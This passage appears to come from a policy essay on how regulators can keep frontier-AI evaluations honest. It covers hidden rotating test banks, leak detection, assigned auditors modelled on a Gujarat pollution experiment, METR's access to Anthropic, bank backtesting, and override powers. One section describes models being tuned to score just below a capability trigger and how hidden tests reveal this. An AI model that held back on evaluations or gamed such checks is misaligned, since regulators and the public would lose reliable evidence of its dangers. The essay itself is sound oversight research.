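Replacing half the bank each time would shorten a question's life to six months, but it would double the cost and leave fewer anchors. The study of an index for the EU recommends updates every six months. That may be enough for broad capability tests, but tests that a developer sees in full each time need faster renewal.

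The schedule also helps the regulator detect leaks. A model that has seen the older questions will do unusually well on them compared with the newest ones. If it scores 80% on the old and 70% on the new, while the reference models lose only two points, the other eight points could be due to a leak. But with 100 questions in each group, chance typically moves the gap by six points. The regulator should therefore compare all 300 older questions with the new ones and wait for a second quarter's results before accusing anyone.

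Good test questions are expensive, especially when they are long tasks. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long a task takes a person. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that a single 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000. At that price, 400 new tasks a year would cost $3.2 million. An agency could afford this to test for a few dangers, though Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on the work. Using fewer tasks is risky. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

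Developers can fairly object to losing the right to sell a product because of a test they could not see. The regulator can give them fair notice without revealing the current questions by publishing the list of dangers, the scoring method, the cut-off, the testing conditions and some retired questions. The Fed's proposed calendar, described by the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), would give the public at least 30 days to comment on draft scenarios and set a date for the final ones. An AI regulator could consult in the same way on the topics and methods of its tests. A developer that fails should be able to have an independent reviewer examine the questions and the model's answers in confidence. The law should also state which version of the test applies, for example the one in force on the day the developer submits its model, so that a quarterly change cannot undo months of preparation.

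## Who runs the tests and how failures are caught

Hidden questions and regular updates achieve little if the people who run the test benefit from a wrong result. A regulator has four main choices of tester:

| Who tests | Who chooses and pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Knows the model best and has the most computing power | Gains from a favourable result |
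| A hired evaluator | The developer | Brings outside expertise | Can lose its customer by reporting bad news |
| An assigned evaluator | The regulator, from a common fund | The developer cannot replace it | The regulator has to set the fee and check the work |
| A state agency | The government | Can demand access and use classified knowledge | Has few experts and may face political pressure |

Developers' own results are too useful to ignore, but the German banks' estimates were reliable only when no capital depended on them. Evaluators that developers hire are tempted to give favorable results, as are rating agencies that borrowers pay. If the state runs the tests, developers no longer pay the evaluator, but one agency's mistake then affects every model. It would be sensible for developers to run routine tests, the state to run weapons tests, and assigned outside evaluators to produce most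 other official results.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its high court introduced yearly audits in 1996 because inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. They also could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

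*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. The researchers randomly split 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

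Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means 75% to 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

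Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

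Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the auditor's measurements.

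Random assignment will be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can test a leading model for dangerous abilities, so they will work with the same developers repeatedly. Back-checks carry over more easily because a regulator can rerun a test on the same model. Suppose an evaluator gains €100,000 from a false report and the regulator repeats one test in five. Honest reporting is then more profitable if the penalty for a false report is more than €500,000, and losing a licence could easily cost an evaluator that much.

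### What evaluators can see in 2026

Outside evaluators of AI have gained much better access this year, although companies still grant it voluntarily. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the organisation examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on catastrophic risk. Evaluators with this kind of access do criticise the companies that grant it. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with too few participants and poorly designed questions.

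In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can redact information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

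METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example of what such access can achieve. METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team saw internal measurements of training progress, figures on computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It neither requested nor received direct access to those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

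Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One analysis of a benchmark index gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the team combined the index with other evidence from inside the company.

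Readers cannot see most of that other evidence. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the October terms give it. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help rival developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

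Anthropic's concern is legitimate, but a regulator could protect the same secrets by receiving the full report in confidence and deciding which parts to publish. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress should demand the unredacted version.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Even with the redactions, the public later learned that the confidential version of its report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it called a higher figure plausible, so a reader of the public version alone would have thought Anthropic was further from a factor of 2 than it believed. Brinsa reports that METR used one indicator in the confidential version to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk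 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR's published criticism is evidence that its ties have not silenced it, but Gyges is right that it lacks authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot revoke its examiners' access.

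### From voluntary access to required audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal system in which auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and practices. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and choose their own measures instead of just confirming the developer's. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed.

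They also propose four assurance levels, which show how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for all leading developers. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

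To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the US accounting watchdog does. These safeguards are sensible, but the auditors in Gujarat also needed certificates and could lose them, and they still passed most of their clients. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but do not choose a method. The experience in Gujarat suggests that regulators should first decide how to reduce that dependence and who will repeat the auditors' tests.

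Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Even if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the state could pay a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests, which was the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform.

### How bank supervisors check trading models

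Even honest evaluators can run a test that has stopped working. Since the 1990s, bank supervisors have used a rule called *backtesting* to detect this problem in trading models. They count how many times in the last 250 trading days (about a year) a bank's daily loss exceeded its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on 1 day in 100.

The original rule bases the capital itself on possible losses over ten days instead of one. A bank's required capital is roughly its recent average ten-day value at risk multiplied by 3, and too many days with excess losses raise the multiplier. For a bank with an average ten-day value at risk of €100 million, the requirement looks like this:

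| Days with excess losses | Zone | Added to the multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | €300 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | €340 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | €350 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | €365 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | €375 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | €385 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | €400 million |

The Basel Committee's revised rules start from a multiplier of 1.5 and add between 0.20 and 0.50, so the percentage increases are almost the same.

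The zones reflect how much a year of results can reveal. An accurate model has an average of 2.5 days with excess losses, but an 11% chance of five or more. A model with twice as many excess losses as it should have still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Because an accurate model can land in the yellow zone, a bank there can try to persuade its supervisor that it was unlucky. An accurate model has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone, so the supervisor presumes that a model there is faulty. The rule fixes the zone boundaries in advance, so a bank cannot bargain over how many failures are too many.

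Failures in loan models take too long to appear for this method to work well. The European Central Bank inspected banks' models directly instead. In its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which ran from 2016 to 2021, inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The corrections raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the reviewed models by about 12%, or €275 billion, which requires €22 billion of additional capital at the 8% minimum.

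The central bank let most banks keep their models, in some cases with limits on their use. Many of the errors concerned data or methods and may have been accidental. But if all of them had been, the corrections should have lowered capital requirements about as often as they raised them, unless inspectors looked harder for errors that favoured the banks.

### Warning signs in AI scores

An AI regulator can look for four signs that a score has stopped working. Each can have a harmless cause:

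| Warning sign | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many results lie just on the favourable side of the cut-off | Developers changed their models to meet it | Give the same models hidden questions |
| Official scores improve but scores on held-out tests do not | The held-out tests have become harder | Run older reference models on both |
| The regulator cannot reproduce a developer's result | The two used different tools or settings | Repeat the test with the developer's exact set-up |
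| Models that passed cause serious incidents | More people use those models | Compare incidents per user with other models |

Here is an example of the first sign, with invented numbers. A capability trigger applies to models that score 50 or more. Over three years, 24 models score between 45 and 55, with 19 below the trigger and 5 at or above it. If about half of such models would normally fall on each side, the chance of 19 or more falling below is about 1 in 300.

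That still doesn't prove gaming. Some developers may have removed dangerous knowledge from their models to stay below the trigger, which is a good result. Duflo and colleagues faced the same question, because factories might have cut their pollution just enough to meet the limit, and they answered it with back-checks. The regulator here gives all 24 models a hidden test, which has 200 questions like the official one:

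| Average score | Official test | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| 19 models below the trigger | 48 | 55 |
| 5 models above the trigger | 52 | 53 |

On average, the models below the trigger score 7 points higher on the hidden test than on the official one, and the others score 1 point higher. Chance typically moves the difference between these gains by about 2.5 points, so a difference of 6 is hard to explain as luck. But the averages do not identify which developers or models held back, because a single model's score can easily change by 5 points between two tests of this length. The regulator should start with the models that gained most, rerun the official test on them with its own tools and examine how their developers trained them.

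Regulators could also apply the Basel zones to results they cannot reproduce. Suppose an agency repeats 20 tests a year and allows a margin of error that an honest result exceeds only 1 time in 20. If all the results are honest, the agency should expect about one mismatch a year. The chance of three or more would be 7.5%, low enough to justify repeating more tests. The chance of five or more would be about 0.3%, and an agency that finds that many should stop relying on the score until it finds the cause.

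Serious incidents are the slowest sign that an evaluation missed a danger, because they are rare. Near misses are more common and can give an earlier warning. For example, a model that passed the evaluation might give a user working instructions for an attack that never takes place.

### Who may override a score

If the law makes a score final, officials may have to clear a model even when they see a warning sign. They therefore need the power to override the score. For example, the European Commission can already designate individual models, and US insurance supervisors can challenge a rating.

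Officials should find it easier to add duties than to remove them, because wrongly exempting a dangerous model usually does more harm than wrongly adding duties to a safe one. A senior official at the agency could add duties for 30 days based on one serious piece of evidence, such as an incident or a failed attempt to reproduce a result. A panel of three could require a second piece of evidence from a different source before extending the decision. Only the panel could remove duties that a score had triggered. Outside evaluators could ask for an override but not order one. Ministers should have no vote, since they may want to protect a national company or punish an unfriendly one.

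The agency should put its evidence in writing and give the developer about two weeks to respond. If the evidence includes secret test questions or a whistleblower's name, an independent reviewer can examine those parts in confidence. The developer could then appeal to a tribunal outside the agency. Duties that take little work, such as incident reporting, should continue during the appeal. If the override delays a release, the tribunal should have to decide within weeks, because a long wait could destroy the product's value even if the developer wins.

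An override power weakens the main advantage of a single-score rule, that developers can work out their duties in advance. A few limits on this power preserve much of that certainty. The law can list the kinds of evidence that justify an override and make every override expire after six months unless the panel renews it based on new evidence. The agency can publish each decision with its reasons, leaving out only dangerous details, so that developers can cite earlier cases and demand the same treatment.

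Officials may also fail to use the power when they should, especially against a large company. To check for this, the agency could give a second panel anonymous files on a random sample of models, including some that nobody challenged, and compare the two panels' decisions. If officials override the same test several times for the same reason, the agency should correct the test.
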